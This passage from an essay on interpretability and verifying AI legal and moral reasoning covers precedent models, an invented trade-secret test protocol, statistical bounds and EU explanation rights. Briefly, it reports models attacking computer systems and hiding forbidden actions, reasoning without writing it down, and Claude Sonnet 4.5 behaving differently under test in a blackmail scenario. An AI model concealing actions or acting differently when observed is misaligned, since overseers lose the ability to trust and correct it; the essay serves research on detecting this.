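Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it had turned to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not write down and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team continues its basic research, but now describes models at several levels of abstraction,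 no longer only in terms of their smallest parts.

Lindsey gives reasons that were less pressing when DeepMind's team decided. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who only read its text may miss more. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

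Much of this work can succeed with only the weaker two of the three claims. A monitor for deceptive intent is useful if the signal is present, and an investigation needs to establish what the model used. Whether a model gives reverse engineering its proper legal weight is a further question, of a kind that neither team has prioritized.

### The case for the older aim

Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* says the hope behind the original programme is that someone who knows how a model works, component by component, could predict its behaviour in new situations, change its goals safely and audit it with high confidence.

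*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes the new approach for favoring projects that improve a metric, whether or not they explain anything. It argues that this happens because work on a model's internals takes more resources than work on its outputs but has to outperform it on the same metrics. A commenter on DeepMind's post objected that nobody could have planned Newton's or Darwin's discoveries around their later uses. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements, which is probably true but doesn't settle whether they will be enough here.

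For legal reasoning, the best argument for the older aim of full reverse engineering is that checks must work in new situations. A dispute usually reaches court because it differs from the precedents in some way, so a check that works only on familiar cases fails where a lawyer most needs it. But a complete description of the network would not be enough. Méloux and colleagues knew every weight in a network with six hidden neurons and still had tens of thousands of explanations to choose from. Full reverse engineering therefore also needs a stricter test of which explanation is right. The most promising candidate so far is to test an explanation's predictions on cases that were not used to build it.

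## What it would take to verify a legal or moral judgment

To test a model's reasoning on new cases, someone must first work out which answers the law requires in them. A testable claim would be that the model never decides against a binding precedent, and that its answer changes with a relevant factor exactly when the precedents require it. "The model reasoned correctly" is too vague to test. Researchers in AI and law have defined what a precedent requires in disputes that lawyers have coded into factors.

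### When a precedent settles a new case

If a plaintiff won an earlier case, a later plaintiff whose case is at least as strong should win too. Lawyers call this a fortiori reasoning. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) describes a simple version called the result model. Under this model, the new plaintiff must win if the new case has every factor that favoured the plaintiff in the precedent, and no factor favouring the defendant that the precedent lacked. The same rule applies to defendants, with the sides exchanged.

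In Bench-Capon's coding, *Mason* had F6, F15 and F21 for the plaintiff and F1 and F16 for the defendant. We can treat it here as an ordinary win for Mason. *Pell v. Dorn* has F2, F6 and F16, plus F21 in the fuller coding. Every factor that favors Dorn also favored the distillery in *Mason*. But Pell lacks F15, because the valve is not a unique product, so under the result model *Mason* does not require a verdict for Pell. The bribe (F2) doesn't change this, because the result model does not let one factor substitute for another.

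Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, developed a more flexible account, the reason model. They assume that a court decides a case by a rule, and that the rule's reason may include only some of the winner's factors. The decision shows that this reason outweighs all the loser's factors in that case taken together, and later courts must not contradict that ranking. Let *R* be the reason and *L* the set of all the loser's factors. As long as the precedents do not contradict each other, a new case must go to the same side if both of these hold (⊆ means "is contained in"):

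*R* ⊆ the new case's factors for that side

the new case's factors for the other side ⊆ *L*

Suppose the reason in *Mason* was F6 and F21. That would fit the fact that the judges did not mention uniqueness when they dealt with easy duplication. Pell has both factors, and Dorn's only factor, F16, was already present in *Mason*, so Pell must win.

If a model mistook F16 for F25, the second condition would fail, and the model would wrongly treat a ruling for Dorn as permitted.

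Bench-Capon and Atkinson argue in *Precedential Constraint* that precedents constrain courts on particular issues, not on whole cases. If they are right, researchers should test the model's answer on each issue, such as whether Dorn used improper means, as well as its verdict.

### A protocol for *Pell v. Dorn*

The precedents, models and numbers in this protocol are invented. The researchers first set the standard by making up a state with three precedents, so that a model cannot answer from memorized real cases.

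| Precedent | For plaintiff | For defendant | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ash v. Birch* | F2, F6 | F1, F16 | Plaintiff | F2 and F6 |
| *Cole v. Drew* | F6, F21 | F16 | Defendant | F16 |
| *Elm v. Ford* | F6, F21 | None | Plaintiff | F6 and F21 |

*Cole v. Drew* is a deliberate departure from *Mason*. In this state, a trade secret claim fails if anyone can take the product apart and nobody paid a bribe. The prompt contains the precedents, the facts and the question "Did Dorn misappropriate a trade secret?" The researchers work out the required answers before they run the model.

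| Version of the case | For Pell | For Dorn | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, valve can be taken apart | F2, F6, F21 | F16 | Yes (*Ash*) |
| Bribe, valve cannot be opened intact | F2, F6, F21 | None | Yes (*Ash*, *Elm*) |
| No bribe, valve can be taken apart | F6, F21 | F16 | No (*Cole*) |
| No bribe, valve cannot be opened intact | F6, F21 | None | Yes (*Elm*) |
| Bribe, and Dorn also took the valve apart | F2, F6, F21 | F16, F25 | Either |

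F16 decides the case if there is no bribe, but otherwise makes no difference. If Dorn's case has both F2 and F25, neither precedent applies, because *Ash* lacked F25 and *Cole* lacked F2, so the researchers can't mark either answer wrong.

Three trade-secret lawyers then code 400 short stories without seeing each other's work. Each story has its own companies, product and type of information. The lawyers agree on every factor in 360 of the stories. The researchers use 60 of these to develop the method and keep the other 300 for the final test.

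The researchers next check the readouts. They train a probe for each factor on ordinary passages and test it on 200 contrastive pairs, in which the two passages use the same words but state different facts. The F16 probe ranks the right passage higher in 194 pairs, and a word classifier does so in 103. If the probe had done no better than the word classifier, the researchers would have had to stop, because they would not have known what they were about to change.

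For each of the 300 stories, they then use an interchange intervention to swap one factor inside the model. To remove F16, for instance, they replace the part of the activation that carries it with the same part from a matching story in which nobody can open the valve intact. They chose that part using only the 60 development stories. A model passes a test if its answer is right both before and after the swap.

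| Swap (100 stories each) | Required answers | Model A passes | Model B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove F16, no bribe | "No", then "yes" | 100 | 97 |
| Remove F2, F16 present | "Yes", then "no" | 100 | 95 |
| Remove F16, bribe present | "Yes" both times | 100 | 61 |

In 36 of its 39 failures in the last row, Model B answers "no" before the swap and "yes" after it, so it treats the possibility of reverse engineering as an excuse for the bribe. The wrong verdicts alone would have shown a problem, and the swap identifies F16 as the cause. Model A passes the last row, where the answer should not change, but a swap that had no effect would give the same result. The top row rules this out, because the same kind of swap changes the answer every time there.

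The researchers also need the usual controls, including random changes of the same size and a copy of the model with random weights. Swapping the colour of the valve should not change the answers. The researchers should also make each change in the text of the story. If the model responds correctly to the change in the text but not to the swap in the activation, they have probably swapped the wrong part of it.

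Another check is to change the precedents. If the plaintiff had won *Cole v. Drew* because of F6 and F21, the answer without a bribe should become "yes". Models do not always use past cases this way. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gave six Claude and GPT models requests to decide under written rules, along with similar past cases. When the past cases had no recorded outcome, all six models approved fewer requests after reading cases that deserved approval than after reading cases that deserved denial, which is the opposite of what a lawyer would expect. Perhaps the new request looked weak by comparison.

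When a model fails, the readouts can help locate the error. Zhang and Ashley suggest that if a case summary leaves out the plaintiff's confidentiality measures, researchers can check whether the readout missed them too. If the readout detected them, the model probably lost the information when it wrote the summary.

### How much 300 tests can establish

Model A passed all 300 tests, but its true failure rate may be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Statisticians ask how large *p* could be before such a clean run became unlikely, with "unlikely" usually set at 5 per cent:

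(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The 95 per cent upper bound is therefore about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same figure, so a bound of 0.1 per cent would require about 3,000 tests without a failure. One failure in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent. Each kind of swap had only 100 tests, so the bound for each kind is about 3 per cent.

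These figures hold only if the tests are independent. If the researchers had written 30 stories and worded each in ten ways, a model that failed one version of a story would probably fail the other nine. In the worst case, the 300 tests would be equivalent to 30 independent ones, and the bound would be 9.5 per cent.

The bound also covers only cases like those tested, which were short stories with three precedents and factors that three lawyers agreed on. It does not apply to an 80-page case file or to the next version of the model. It holds only if the model behaves the same way in a test as in a real case, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not always do in the blackmail scenario.

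### Vague terms and unlisted factors

The researchers set aside the 40 stories on which the lawyers disagreed, but critics will say that legal judgment matters most in those stories. Many legal terms are open-textured, meaning that they have clear cases but no limits fixed in advance. The EU's directive on trade secrets, for example, protects information only if its holder took "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret. A guarded vault is enough and an open shelf is not, but lawyers can argue about a locked drawer whose key hangs beside it.

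Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint*, place this problem in a separate step, in which someone turns facts into factors before any precedent applies. The protocol tests that step only where the lawyers agree, but researchers can still run some checks on the 40 stories where they disagree. If two lawyers find security measures and one does not, a model that is 99 per cent sure either way is overconfident. Researchers can also add precautions to a story one at a time, such as a better lock, and check that the model does not become less likely to find security measures. They can do this without knowing where the border lies.

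The list of factors may also be incomplete. Horty and Bench-Capon acknowledge that judges rarely if ever mention factors as such, and that the number of factors in a case depends partly on the analyst. They discuss an example in which hot weather favours jogging and wet weather counts against it, but the combination favours it. They solve this by treating "hot and wet" as a third factor. This is reasonable, but an analyst who can add factors after seeing the results can make almost any decision fit the precedents. Researchers testing a model therefore have to publish their list of factors before they run it.

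They can search for unlisted influences by changing details that no factor covers, such as the victim's occupation, which affected SaulLM's verdicts on robbery. But they can't require the model to ignore everything outside the list. If Dorn had threatened the engineer's family instead of paying a bribe, a good judge would have taken the threat into account, yet CATO has no factor for threats. Lawyers would have to decide whether each unlisted influence is legally relevant, so this part of the check can't be automated.

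### Precedents that conflict

The rule for applying precedents assumes that they do not contradict each other, but real ones sometimes do. Di Florio and colleagues give an example from trade-secret law. In one case, a plaintiff who had taken security measures won, although the product could be reverse engineered and the plaintiff had disclosed the secret to outsiders. In another, the product could also be reverse engineered and the plaintiff had also taken security measures, but the defendant won, even though the defendant had obtained the secret by deception and the plaintiff had disclosed nothing.

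A new case has all four factors. It is at least as strong for the plaintiff as the case the plaintiff won, because it adds deception, and at least as strong for the defendant as the case the defendant won, because it adds disclosure. The a fortiori rule therefore requires that both sides win.

Di Florio and colleagues resolve conflicts between precedents by recording which court decided each case and when. They exclude decisions by courts without authority over the present one and decisions that a court has since overruled. If precedents still conflict, the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. To test whether a model follows these rules, researchers could add courts and dates to the prompt, swap them between two conflicting precedents, and check whether the model's answer changes to favor the other side.

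When precedents still conflict, a court can be held to a weaker requirement, that it add no new contradictions to the existing ones. *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) proves that under this requirement every case has at least one permitted decision, and a court never has to decide for both sides.

The requirement is also practical to check. CATO has 13 factors for each side, so comparing every possible set of plaintiff factors with every set of defendant factors would take 2²⁶, or about 67 million, comparisons. Canavotto's shortcut takes at most two comparisons per precedent, or at most 296 for CATO's 148 cases.

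The same idea makes the open cases useful. Precedent allows either answer when Dorn both bribed the engineer and took the valve apart, but once the model has answered, the researchers can add its decision to the list of precedents. If the model found for Pell because of the bribe and the security measures, it should also find for the plaintiff in the next case where the plaintiff's position is at least as strong.

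### Published reasons and actual causes

Some lawyers will object to looking inside the model at all, because this holds it to a standard that no judge has to meet. Courts review a judge's published reasons, and in *United States v. Morgan* (1941) the US Supreme Court assumed that nobody may question a judge about the thinking behind a decision.

Judges would not always meet this standard. *Judge AI* (2026) compares GPT with 31 judges and a group of students who had decided the same appeal in an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. Everyone wrote a short paragraph of reasons. In three instances, a judge's decision did not match the judge's stated reasons, although with so few judges a few mismatches can look like a high rate. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the extent to which considerations other than precedent influence judges in general as "hotly debated and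 difficult to determine".

The objection is partly right, since the model's activations add nothing for a reader who only wants to know whether an opinion justifies its verdict. That reader can read the opinion and check it against the law.

But courts do sometimes consider what caused a decision. A judge who owns shares in Dorn must step aside, however good the opinion would be, because courts do not trust reasons written by someone with a stake in the result. A lawyer who plans to use a model on the next hundred cases has a similar concern about verdicts that are right for the wrong reason. A model can also produce reasons much more easily than a judge can. GPT mentioned precedent in 99 per cent of its explanations, compared with 61 per cent for the judges. GPT's decisions did depend on precedent in this experiment, but a model that had learned only how opinions usually sound could mention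 it just as often.

### Many rules fit the same answers

A deeper objection comes from the philosophy of language. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. He defines "quus" as an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Every answer this person has given fits "quus" as well as "plus". Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the person determines which rule they were following.

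In a legal version, Model A might follow the precedents unless the plaintiff's drawings run to more than 1,000 pages, in which case it finds for the defendant. If none of the 300 stories mentions drawings that long, this rule fits every result. More stories would eliminate this rule, but infinitely many others would still fit.

Evidence from inside the model helps somewhat. If the verdict depends on F2, F6, F16 and F21, and researchers find nothing in the model that tracks the number of pages, the strange rule becomes less plausible. But researchers have only a finite number of recorded runs, and several algorithms can fit even a fully known network of six neurons. Kripke argues that a machine's construction does not settle which rule it follows, because machines can malfunction and the construction alone does not determine which outputs count as malfunctions.

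This last point is only a minor problem for legal verification. The standard comes from statutes and courts, so researchers don't need to find it in the model. The argument also applies to judges and calculators, and people rely on both. In practice, researchers can choose cases that tell apart the rules a model is likely to have learned. Model A might treat F16 as an excuse, follow real trade-secret law from memory, or favour whoever seems to be the victim. The five versions of *Pell v. Dorn* distinguish all three from the correct rule.

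People are poor at guessing which rules a model is likely to use. Few lawyers would have thought to test whether a robbery verdict depends on the victim being a programmer. The best argument for combining altered cases with a search through the model's features is that the search may reveal an influence nobody thought to vary.

### Moral judgments

Suppose Pell's valve has a defect that could injure people, and Pell knows about it but does nothing. An engineer who promised to keep the drawings confidential sends them to a safety regulator. Someone who judges acts by their consequences will probably approve, but someone who takes promises more seriously may say the engineer should have warned Pell first. No higher court can settle whether the engineer acted wrongly, so the researchers cannot fill in the column of required answers.

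Some experiments avoid this problem by using the model's own opinion as the standard. Liga and Yu steered a model on pairs of moral sentences and had to decide in advance which way each answer should move. To do this, they had the model complete the contrasting sentence, then used an automatic scorer or a word list to classify the completion as permissive or restrictive. This is a sensible way to test control over a model's stance, but success means only that the answer moved towards the stance in the model's other completion, which may or may not be a good moral judgment.

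Researchers can still test a moral judgment for consistency. If a model gives a probability of 0.8 that the engineer's act was acceptable and 0.5 that it was not acceptable, at least one figure is wrong under any moral theory. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports tests of this kind on non-moral questions. Models often failed, especially on tests involving negation, and in many examples they violated the logical constraint more than an uninformed baseline did. Larger models were not always more consistent, although the paper warns against concluding that they reason worse overall.

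Researchers could apply a stricter test by treating a model's earlier moral judgments as precedents and checking that new ones add no contradictions. They would need a list of morally relevant factors and the side each one favours. People may agree on this list more easily than on a verdict. Most would accept that preventing an injury counts for the engineer and that breaking a promise counts against, even if they disagree about which matters more.

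The third option is to supply the standard, which makes the required answers definite. For example, the prompt could include the principle that an employee may break a promise of confidentiality only to prevent serious physical harm, and only after warning the employer.

| Serious harm likely | Employer warned | May the engineer send the drawings? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
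| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No |

Researchers can swap "warned" inside the model just as they swapped F16. The answer should change when serious harm is likely and stay at "no" when it isn't. An AI company that publishes the principles its models should follow has in effect supplied such a standard, and outsiders could hold the company to it. The standard would still contain open-textured words, since people will disagree about what counts as "serious".

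None of these tests can show that a judgment is right. A model that always sides with employers would be consistent, and a model can apply a bad principle without error. At most, researchers could report that a model applied a particular principle correctly in a particular kind of case, which no one can yet say of a model's moral verdicts.

### What the law requires

European law already gives some people a right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only individuals have this right, so the engineer might be able to use it, but Pell and Dorn could not because they are companies.

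The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The company behind the assessment told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it gave her also suggested that her credit was very good, contradicting the result that had led to the refusal.

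The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court added that it could be enough to tell her the extent to which different data about her would have changed the result.

The words "actually applied" exclude a plausible explanation invented after the decision. If a language model made the decision, an unfaithful chain of thought would not meet the requirement. But the Court's suggestion about different data describes an experiment on the inputs, which a company can run without examining the model's activations. A complete attribution graph would probably fail for the same reason as the list of every step.

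Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a second right. People who suffer certain adverse effects from a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system can ask the deployer, the organisation using the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right could cover a ruling by a judge who relied on a model's analysis.

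The date from which people can use this right is not entirely clear. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, nine days after the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the duties that follow, will apply to systems used in the administration of justice only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not among the postponed sections, so it appears to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not yet apply, so someone who relied on it before December 2027 could expect a dispute over whether it has any effect.

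Neither law mentions activations, and testing the model on altered inputs will probably be enough to check most explanations. Internal evidence would matter most in a dispute about whether an explanation is true. Suppose a court's model ruled against the engineer, and the court says the bribe was decisive. The engineer suspects the model was influenced by his nationality. Names, addresses and letters throughout the file indicate his nationality, so it would be difficult to change every trace of it without changing anything else. Finding and removing the model's representation of nationality might be a better test, provided that the researchers use the controls described above.

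The deployer often could not run that test because it has no access to a commercial model's activations. The developer has access but may regard the activations as a trade secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court ruled that when the GDPR applies, a company cannot simply refuse disclosure on that ground. The company must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.
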